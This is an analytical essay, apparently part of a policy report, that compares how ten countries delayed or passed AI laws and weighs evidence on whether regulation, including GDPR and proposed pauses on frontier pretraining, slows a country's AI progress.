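| South Korea | 2018 | AI Basic Act | Adopted December 2024, in force January 2026 | Penalties suspended until January 2027 | A "guidance period" for companies | Unclear duties |
| Japan | 2017 | AI Promotion Act | Adopted May 2025, fully in force September 2025; no fines | None | Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many people are anxious about it | A long preference for voluntary guidelines |
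| United Kingdom | 2018 | Bill on the most powerful models, promised July 2024 | Not introduced by December 2026 | Bill not introduced | "This is not something any one country could pass a law for" | Disagreement within government |
| Canada | 2017 | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Introduced June 2022, lapsed January 2025 | Bill left to lapse | Canada should stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" | The parliamentary session ended |
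| Australia | 2018 | Mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, proposed September 2024 | Set aside in December 2025 | Bill not introduced | Existing laws are a sound basis | Domestic advice to look for gaps in existing law first |
| Brazil | 2021 | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, then sent to the lower house | Slow passage, but no official date to miss | None; the government backed the bill | Disputes over copyright and scope |
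| India | 2018 | No general law; national guidelines, November 2025 | Guidelines voluntary; binding labelling rules since February 2026 | None | "A separate law to regulate AI is not needed" | Existing laws already cover many harms |
| Vietnam | 2021 | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Adopted December 2025, in force March 2026 | None | The law expresses a national vision for AI | Few developers with much to lose |
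| Kazakhstan | 2024 | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Signed November 2025, in force January 2026 | None | Part of a plan to become a digital country | A president who faces little opposition |

### South Korea: a law without fines

South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Its parliament nevertheless passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, during the political crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief declaration of martial law. The Act supports the industry but also requires companies to tell users when a service runs on generative AI, label its output, and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care, hiring and lending.

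The duties took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government suspended fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial sum for a large company, so the suspension cannot have done much to protect South Korea's leading developers from foreign competition.

Confusion about the duties is a better explanation. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September, 212 of them about the transparency duties, even though the ministry had already published detailed guidance. Companies were also still unsure which systems counted as high-impact.

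In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to suspend fines for longer. It argued that fining companies before the detailed criteria were final would cause confusion, according to ETNews's *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (2026). The request was one of 169 regulatory changes the federation sought, in fields including energy, so AI was part of a general campaign against regulation. Smaller companies and start-ups said they were not ready.

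The government is revising its guidance on high-impact systems. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish by the middle of that year, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Fines could begin up to five months before companies know which systems the strictest duties cover. The missing criteria would be a good explanation for extending the suspension until the guidance is ready, but a weaker one for extending it with no end date.

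Race pressure is easier to see in the direction of policy than in the suspension of fines. The Seoul Shinmun headline includes the quote "no room to slow AI", a response to the international debate about slowing development. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that, under amendments that took effect in July 2026, public bodies should consider AI products first when they buy, and people who have trouble using AI get added support. In November the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, except in defence and security, which the Act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). ETNews reported a month later that a group advising the science ministry had drafted changes that would minimise regulation of general-purpose AI and leave AI agents to current law.

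At an event in October, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised South Korea as a model for other countries because it put guidance before punishment in the Act's first year (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS has to comply with the Act, so its praise suggests that the first year was easy for companies but doesn't show that the Act worked.

### The United Kingdom: a promise without a bill

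The United Kingdom has no general AI law. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five common principles within their own fields, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) found this arrangement still in place in August 2026. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised stricter rules for the largest developers. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on companies building the most powerful models.

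British ministers first suggested that an AI bill would appear within months. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. By then, a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries over training data had held up a separate data bill in the House of Lords.

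On 6 December 2026, the BBC asked Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds about a law to slow frontier AI, and he gave a new reason against one. He said that the most advanced models came first from the United States and later from China, and that Britain might lose access to them if it passed such a law. "That would be counterproductive", he said. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the exchange at length. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and the foreign intelligence service, MI6.

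Reynolds said that foreign developers might refuse to supply Britain, which would then fall behind countries that still had their models. This fear is related to race pressure, but it is about losing access to foreign models rather than British developers losing to foreign ones. He feared the reverse of the Brussels effect, with companies giving up a medium-sized market to avoid its rules. His fear would be more convincing if developers had withdrawn from the EU when its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, but they have stayed, though they have sometimes released products there late.

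His reason also fits the promised bill poorly. The bill would require powerful models to be tested, not slow them down, and companies already share models with British government testers voluntarily. A reason given in December 2026 also cannot explain why no bill appeared in 2025. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

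The government now hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to establish common safeguards before it legislates at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A government in the trust game described earlier would behave this way, but so would one that wanted a respectable reason to wait. A G20 agreement on safeguards could show which explanation is right, because a government that had sincerely been waiting for others would then introduce its bill.

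### Vietnam and Kazakhstan: early laws far from the frontier

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law devoted to AI on 10 December 2025, six months after passing a digital industry law with a chapter on AI. The AI law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems need an assessment before use, and providers have to label some AI-generated content. The law also sets up a development fund and lets companies test products under relaxed rules.

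The law took effect on 1 March 2026, although systems already in use have another year to comply, or 18 months if they serve health care, education or finance. These grace periods were in the law from the start, so they do not count as delay, but they mean many of the duties have yet to be tested in practice.

In December 2024, the leadership of Vietnam's Communist Party set a goal for the country to be among the top three in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030. The government seems to have thought that a law would help it reach this goal by making the rules predictable for investors and giving the state a legal basis for its support. Because Vietnam mostly uses foreign models, much of the burden of regulation also falls on foreign suppliers.

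Kazakhstan moved even faster. It approved its first AI strategy in July 2024, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed an AI law 16 months later. The law bans some uses, including systems that manipulate people or score them on their social behaviour, and requires labels on AI-generated content.

Both laws share features with the EU's AI Act, such as categories of risk and a list of forbidden uses. The Jackson School of International Studies observes that some countries have adopted the Act's language of risk and parts of its design, while others have chosen more fragmented rules. A government that can borrow a structure needs less time to write a law. Vietnam and Kazakhstan also have parliaments that rarely block what the leadership wants, so neither government had to negotiate with an opposition as Canada's and Brazil's did.

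We can therefore learn little from the two countries about how governments behave when they have a leading AI industry to protect. They are more useful as evidence against the broader claim that competitive pressure now keeps every country from regulating. If that were true, two countries trying to catch up would have been unlikely to pass general laws at the height of the race.

### Counting the pattern

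Under the definitions used here, four of the nine other governments delayed binding rules: South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Including China, which has no general AI law, the total is five of ten. India might be a sixth, because its ministers presented plans in 2023 for a Digital India Act that would have covered high-risk AI but had still not published a draft two years later.

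Only Canada clearly named competition as a reason for holding back on AI regulation. Evan Solomon, its first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the government would put less weight on regulation so that the economy could benefit from AI. He added that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints. But the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had lapsed five months earlier, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended. The bill had been stuck in committee for more than a year, and critics had complained that it left too much for ministers to decide later. Competition may therefore explain only why Canada did not revive the bill.

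The British case is borderline, because Reynolds feared losing access to models rather than losing a race. Australia's government argued mainly that its existing laws were adequate. The Productivity Commission, which advises it on the economy, had recommended pausing the guardrails until a review had checked those laws for gaps. Australia wants to attract AI investment, which can lead a government to give this reason, but the World Bank gives countries the same advice without mentioning a race.

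South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, four of the nine countries, passed a general AI law. At least three of them were openly trying to catch up or climb in the rankings. Japan's government argued for its law by citing the country's weak position in AI. Concern about competition therefore does not distinguish the governments that delayed from those that legislated.

The AI race may still have affected the laws these countries passed. Japan's law imposes no fines and asks companies only to cooperate with government policy. It was light from the first draft, so it counts as neither delayed nor weakened. If fear of falling behind leads officials to propose an undemanding law in the first place, counting delayed and weakened laws will miss that effect. South Korea's low fines may be another example.

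India has no general AI law, but it does regulate some uses of AI. In March 2024 its IT ministry told large platforms to get permission before releasing untested AI models, but withdrew the demand two weeks later after start-ups protested. The 2025 national guidelines rejected a separate AI law as unnecessary given the risks at the time. Yet in February 2026 the government introduced binding rules on labelling synthetic media and shortened the time platforms have to remove illegal content. Much like China, India held back on rules for developers but moved quickly on deepfakes.

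### Why ten cases cannot settle the cause

Researchers choosing ten countries to compare tend to pick notable cases, such as those with a famous delay or a surprisingly early law. Most governments have neither, so a count that leaves them out could make both delay and rivalry look more common than they are. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* also describes its own selection of countries as unrepresentative.

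Ten cases are also too few to separate the many possible explanations. The three countries that shelved or never introduced their planned rules are the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They have similar parliaments and legal traditions, share a king, and belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, so American influence is only one possible cause. The chance of picking exactly these three at random from nine countries is 1 in 84, but that doesn't show which shared feature matters, if any. Anyone who looks for a common feature after seeing the results will find several, and most will be irrelevant.

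The governments' decisions were also connected, which a simple count of cases ignores. South Korea, Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed their laws within a single year, soon after the EU had adopted its AI Act and while public interest in AI was high. The four laws may be closer to a single event than to four separate decisions. Britain was also watching US policy.

The reasons governments give for delay may also differ from their real ones. A minister who delays a bill because the cabinet is divided will seldom say so, and may say "we must not fall behind" because it sounds better. A minister who does fear falling behind may prefer to talk about clarity for business. The table's column of official reasons therefore shows only which arguments governments were willing to make in public.

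### What statistical studies have found

No published study appears to test what predicts the date of a country's first AI law. Some studies address similar questions, but none of them measures race pressure.

*Destined for Balance* (Sun and Chen, 2025) examines why some states centralise AI governance in the national government while others spread it among local governments, companies and researchers. It compares the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia on income, research capacity and ethical risk. Among high-income countries, those with strong research capacity tended to decentralise governance, and those with weaker capacity tended to centralise it. Ethical risk mattered less than income and research capacity.

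They use fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. If each of three conditions is either high or low, there are eight possible combinations, and the study covers only eight countries, so one unusual country can change the result. The study also counts national strategies together with national laws, so its results are weak evidence about binding rules. Sun and Chen still offer a relevant explanation. They argue that countries with strong AI companies share power with those companies to gain from their innovation, which would give leading countries a reason to regulate lightly.

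The LessWrong post looked at timing more directly. It listed regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 and found that they rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards, or from about two a year to twelve. It also tested whether public attention, measured by Google searches, predicted regulation, but the results were inconclusive because attention, news coverage and new technology all rose together. A test of race pressure would have the same problem, because race pressure grew over the same years. The increase in regulatory events makes it hard to argue that the race has reduced the total amount of AI rule-making in the world, though there might have been more without the race.

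American states offer far more cases. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analysed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026. It found that bills reached a floor vote mainly if leaders sent them to a specialist committee, and that their passage into law then depended mostly on support from both parties. Neither factor has anything to do with China, and similar ones may affect bills in national parliaments. Canada's bill, for example, never got out of committee.

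An earlier study, *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*, found that states with higher unemployment were less likely to set up AI policies, and suggests that their governments did not want to seem careless about jobs. If so, economic worry can hold back AI rules even without a foreign rival, and a study of countries would need to control for it.

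*Lawful but Awful* (2025) plotted the year of each country's first law against online misinformation against its income per person. Poorer countries tended to pass these laws earlier, but the relationship was weak. Vietnam and Kazakhstan would fit that pattern, but South Korea and Japan would not.

A proper test for AI laws could use a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without a law will pass one in a given year. In its usual form, that chance is

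h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × race pressure + β₂ × income + …)

where h₀(t) is the chance in year t for a country that scores zero on every factor. The common term h₀(t) absorbs shocks such as ChatGPT that affect every country at once. If race pressure delays laws, β₁ is negative. An exp(β₁) of 0.5, for example, would mean that one more unit of race pressure halves the yearly chance of a law. The model can also include countries that have no law yet, which a comparison of adoption dates has to leave out.

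Too few countries have passed a general AI law for this comparison to measure the effect of race pressure precisely. Suppose researchers divided the nine countries into those under strong and weak race pressure, and each group had passed two of the four laws. The 95 percent margin of error would run from about one-seventh of the estimate to seven times it. A finding that race pressure halves the chance of a law would then be compatible with anything from a 93 percent reduction in that chance to more than a tripling of it.

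Researchers could include more countries or count narrower laws. Comparitech's *AI legislation* compares 178 countries on 11 measures, including whether they have enacted or proposed AI laws and whether those laws carry fines. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) gives yearly counts for the G20 countries. Neither source includes a measure of race pressure, so researchers would have to build one from budgets, chip policies or parliamentary speeches, and settle on it before looking at when each country legislated.

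## Whether regulation slows a country's AI

The case for delaying AI rules assumes that rules would make a country lose its place in the race. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* divides this premise into three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow a country enough to matter, and that getting ahead makes a country safer despite the risks of rushing. Abiri argues that the case for delay needs all three assumptions and that none holds.

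The evidence supports him only in part. America's lead over China is short, but privacy law cost European companies money. No study appears to have measured how a binding rule affects the most advanced AI developers.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri thinks that leads in AI don't last long because knowledge spreads. Computing gets cheaper, so a latecomer can match an earlier model for much less money. Many developers publish their models' weights (their parameters), which lets anyone download and adapt them. Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs. If rivals catch up within months, a government that gives up safety rules for speed accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

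The lag in late 2026 is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures by how many days open-weight models trail the best closed ones. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

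Other estimates of the lag are longer. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei can see his company's unreleased models, while public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test.

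In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to compare models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark suits the models of a particular period. For example, once all the best models score nearly full marks on an old test, it can no longer show which is ahead.

The gap in computing is much larger. China has roughly one-tenth of America's computing power, by one estimate (*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*, 2026). Abiri gave about the same ratio in 2025, so Chinese models seem to have stayed close to American ones without China closing the computing gap. The shortage still affects Chinese companies. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, *China's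 open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026).

The short lag in models suggests that any single American advance soon loses its value, as Abiri argues, but it also means that a rule that delayed American developers by four months might let China catch up. The large gap in computing, however, suggests that the United States has an advantage that a few months of safety testing would not remove, because it depends on chips and data centres. Computing also determines how many customers a country's companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, neither of which a model's test score measures.

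There are two good replies to Abiri. One is that a lead can last even if each advance behind it is short-lived. If American companies are three months ahead this year, next year and the year after, they have led throughout. The other is that a lead of a few months could matter far more if AI takes over AI research, because the first country to automate that research might pull away before its rival automated it too. Abiri's evidence comes from years when people did most of the research, so it cannot rule this out.

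### What privacy law cost European companies

The second assumption Abiri disputes is that regulation greatly slows a country's AI, though he calls it the "low drag" assumption. The best evidence on it comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so economists have had years to study its effects.

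| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Jia, Jin and Wagman, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018) | Start-up funding in the EU and the US, before and after May 2018 | 17.6 percent fewer deals a week in the EU, and 39.6 percent less money in an average deal |
| Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) | 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, 2016 to 2019 | About a third of apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half |
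| Chen, Frey and Presidente, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) | Companies that sell more and less to the EU, in 61 countries | Profits fell 8 percent and sales 2 percent at exposed companies |
| Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) | EU and US customers of a large cloud provider | EU companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less processing |

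All four studies found negative effects, and they used different data, so the results are hard to dismiss as a quirk of one method. But each study has limits. The funding study covered only the first months of the law. If investors moved money from European to American start-ups, its comparison counts the shift twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The app study relies mainly on changes over time, because most apps are available worldwide and there was no similar group of apps unaffected by the law. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users.

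In the study of profits, small technology companies lost almost twice as much as the average company, while large ones were relatively unaffected. The study sorted companies by how much they sold to Europe, not by where they were based. An American company with European customers had to follow the GDPR, and a European company that sold only outside Europe was less exposed. A law like this puts a country's own companies at a disadvantage only to the extent that they depend more on its market than their foreign rivals do.

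These findings are most relevant to small companies that build AI products from personal data, such as a start-up that predicts which patients will miss appointments. The GDPR already applies to them, and an AI law would add to their costs. The findings are much less relevant to companies like OpenAI or DeepSeek. California's law on advanced AI covers only a few very large developers, whereas the GDPR covers almost every business with a customer list. None of the four studies measured how good a country's best technology was, and a country can lose thousands of little-used apps without falling behind in AI.

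### Estimates for the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. The Commission was promoting the law, so it had reason to choose modest figures. Its draft also did not yet include duties for general-purpose models.

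Opponents have quoted far higher numbers. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, put the cost at €400,000 per company and predicted that the Act would reduce European AI investment by 20 percent over five years. Both figures match a 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules. In that report, €400,000 was the most that a small or medium-sized company might pay for a high-risk system, much of it for setting up quality management from scratch.

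Researchers at the think tank CEPS, which helped produce the Commission's cost study, objected that the report had misused their work. They wrote that the highest costs applied only to companies with no existing quality controls, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk. The 20 percent forecast is therefore weak evidence. Nobody can yet check these estimates against experience, because the high-risk duties have not begun to apply.

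### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have also delayed AI products in the EU. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Meta released its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU 18 months later, after a dispute over using people's posts as training data. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in March 2025, five months after their American release, and blamed the delay on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms.

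These delays hurt Europeans who wanted the products. But privacy and competition law caused them, not the AI Act, and all three products were American. European developers may have gained from a few months without competition from them. The delays show that rules can slow the use of AI in a country, which is different from slowing the country's own developers.

In a similar case, the United States government restricted Anthropic's Fable model for non-Americans, and Anthropic decided that it could comply only by blocking the model for everybody, according to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. A narrow rule can thus affect far more people than it covers if a company cannot separate the users it covers from the rest.

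### Bradford's "false choice"

Europe has strict digital rules and few leading technology companies, and many people conclude that the first caused the second. Anu Bradford disputes this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She accepts that digital rules can be expensive, especially for smaller companies, but thinks other causes explain most of Europe's lag:

- **Capital.** European start-ups have a harder time raising large sums, because capital markets are small and split along national lines.
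- **A fragmented market.** A company that expands across the EU still meets different languages, national laws and customs.
- **Failure.** Harsh bankruptcy rules discourage people from starting risky companies.
- **Talent.** Europe attracts fewer skilled immigrants than the United States, and strict employment law makes it harder for companies to change course.

The Brookings commentary uses some of the same facts to argue the opposite. It reports that the United States attracted €62.5 billion of private AI investment, compared with €9 billion for the EU and the United Kingdom together. It also cites a study in which German technology workers earned 48 percent, and French workers 37 percent, of what Americans earned in the same jobs. It attributes such gaps to regulation. But none of the AI Act's duties applied when Brookings published these figures, and Google, Amazon and Facebook were giants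 before the GDPR existed. Low pay and scarce capital fit Bradford's explanation at least as well.

Her argument does not refute the GDPR studies. Bankruptcy law and language barriers were much the same in 2017 and 2019, so they cannot explain why European start-ups lost funding relative to American ones right after the GDPR took effect. Long-standing conditions may explain most of the gap between Europe and the United States, while regulation widens it somewhat. If so, a government that delayed an AI law to catch up would be addressing one of the smaller causes.

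### Whether rules can save time

Abiri goes further than Bradford and argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Some of his examples are stronger than others.

His best example is the regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under supervision. The British financial regulator opened the first in the mid-2010s. Companies that took part raised about 15 percent more money and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. The regulator also authorised them 40 percent faster than usual, though that figure compares the sandbox with the usual approval process, not with having no rules. The sandbox shows that a regulator can make its own rules less of a burden by helping companies follow them.

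He also points to American drug approval. The median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress let the regulator charge fees to pay for more reviewers and set deadlines. Well-funded regulators are evidently faster. But 9.9 months is more than three times Kimi's 93-day lag, so an AI model review of that length would be far too slow for anyone worried about China, unless developers could work on the next model during the review.

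Other examples don't fit the claim. IBM reported that common standards for tracking the origin of data cut the time it needed to clear data by more than half, but a company can adopt such standards without a law. In one survey, 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main source of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI. California's rule that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles helped create a market for electric cars. A duty to test AI models does not create customers in the same way.

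Abiri's evidence from China supports both sides of the question of whether regulation slows AI. To show that China also regulates, he notes that Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment, a serious delay for a company trying to catch up with ChatGPT. He also reports that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork. Both the delay and the faster approvals concerned public release, and Baidu could keep improving its model while it waited.

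Abiri admits that bad rules do harm. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He reasonably concludes that how a rule is designed matters more than whether it exists. But a government that doubts it can design good rules still has a reason to wait.

### A six-week delay at the frontier

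None of this evidence concerns the most capable models, where a delay would matter most to the race. Anthropic provided a rare example of such a delay in November 2026, when it announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

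The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagrees. It estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thought the true figure was probably slightly higher.

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI progress accelerates as AI does more of the research. The delay is how much later AI would reach a given level with a policy than without it. Because many inputs are uncertain, the model produces a wide range of estimates, and the median is the middle one.

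A six-week delay to pretraining sets Anthropic back only a few days because its research continues. Staff can still design better training methods, run experiments and improve existing models through later stages of training. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. If the new model made research 6 percent faster, an invented number for illustration, going without it for 42 days would set research back by 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

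The group also modelled Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's single six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

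A two-week wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new AI model and the lost time adds up. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the effect is limited because researchers can still use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

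All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a promising result will be useful in practice. That one change moved the date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The 2-to-3-day figure also assumes that developers can make a lot of progress without a new round of pretraining, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think plausible in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If a dangerous capability did require the postponed model, the delay would be closer to the full six weeks. The group also wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so it has a reason to regard voluntary measures as too weak.

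When one company delays alone, as Anthropic did, its competitors continue, and one of them may reach the dangerous capability first. The company also risks losing customers and staff to them. A rule binding every American developer would remove that risk at home, making a longer delay easier to bear, but it would slow the whole country relative to China. It could also cover the research that Anthropic continued during its delay. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already, with little preparation, require all American companies to slow frontier development.

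Limiting only pretraining could cause problems later, however. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better methods they weren't allowed to use. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump. A rival that stole the methods could apply them immediately.

### How much delay would cost the lead

These estimates allow a rough comparison. If China's progress continued at the same pace, a rule would end the United States' lead only if it set American progress back by more than China's lag. Anthropic's delay of 2 to 3 days and a 14-day wait are both far below 93 days. The effect of a 60-to-90-day wait on nearly all white-collar work, 3.5 to 5 months, is longer than Kimi's 93-day lag but shorter than Amodei's 6 to 12 months.

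Much of the disagreement about frontier rules therefore depends on which measure of the lag is right and how much a rule slows progress. Lifland, who wants a slowdown of many years, agrees that the American lead is far too short for one. He concludes that the United States would need an international agreement, not that it should keep racing.

The comparison also assumes that China would keep moving at full speed while America slowed, which some researchers dispute. Chinese companies have trained their own models on the outputs of better American ones, a method called distillation. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China* describes the argument that, because of this reliance, slower progress in America would also slow China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes the reliance on distillation to Chinese companies' limited computing power.

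The comparison with a water skier is only partly right, because a skier cannot overtake the boat. Suppose American progress stopped for six months and China was three months behind. China could spend the first three months catching up with models that already existed. After that, it would have to make new advances itself with a tenth of the computing power. If it then advanced at a third of the earlier American pace, it would end the six months one month ahead. The United States could therefore lose its lead during a long halt even if China slowed down a great deal.

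A rule that only delayed public release might instead lengthen the American lead, because American companies would continue their research while Chinese developers waited longer for new models to learn from. The Economist expects Chinese companies to need more time to match Mythos, partly because American developers are already restricting distillation. The American companies would, however, earn less from their models during the delay.

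The opposing view is that regulation would give China the lead. Brookings argued in 2024 that China was pursuing AI supremacy through state investment and by moving civilian technology into its armed forces, while the United States relied on private companies. On this view, rules that took money from research or discouraged start-ups would weaken America's main strength. The argument is more convincing for broad, expensive rules than for safety tests of a few large developers. Brookings accepted narrow laws against clear harms, such as sexual deepfakes.

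China might also choose to slow down. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin called the belief that it would keep racing even if the United States slowed down "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Xi Jinping called for strong regulation at a Shanghai conference in 2026, and China's UN ambassador asked for global "guardrails" that September. These statements are weak evidence that China would match an American slowdown, because its existing rules place few limits on research into powerful models.

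### Whether speed brings security

Finally, Abiri disputes the assumption that getting ahead makes a country safer, even without safeguards. In the near term, he argues, deregulation removes the best defences against cheap fakes and propaganda, such as labels that show where a video came from and fines for platforms that ignore abuse. He expects that within a few years AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and governments would need tests of dangerous models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, he argues, countries that rush to build AI more capable than people may lose control of it.

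This argument conflicts with Abiri's claim that leads are short. If foreign developers match American models within months and publish the weights, an attacker can use a foreign model that American rules do not cover. A safeguard inside an American chatbot then delays the attacker by only a few months, which is also the most that racing adds to a country's lead. Abiri's case is stronger for rules that protect the targets of an attack. A laboratory that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous one whichever country's AI designed it.

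Defenders of racing can reply that a lead of a few months is sometimes enough to matter. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, which gave American companies a chance to repair security holes before an adversary had a similar model. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, it might have used those months to break into American companies' systems.

But the lead was useful for defence because Anthropic held the model back. If it had released Mythos to everyone immediately, attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders. Security in this case required both a lead and restraint in using it. Anthropic chose to hold back, but a rule would be needed for a company that did not.
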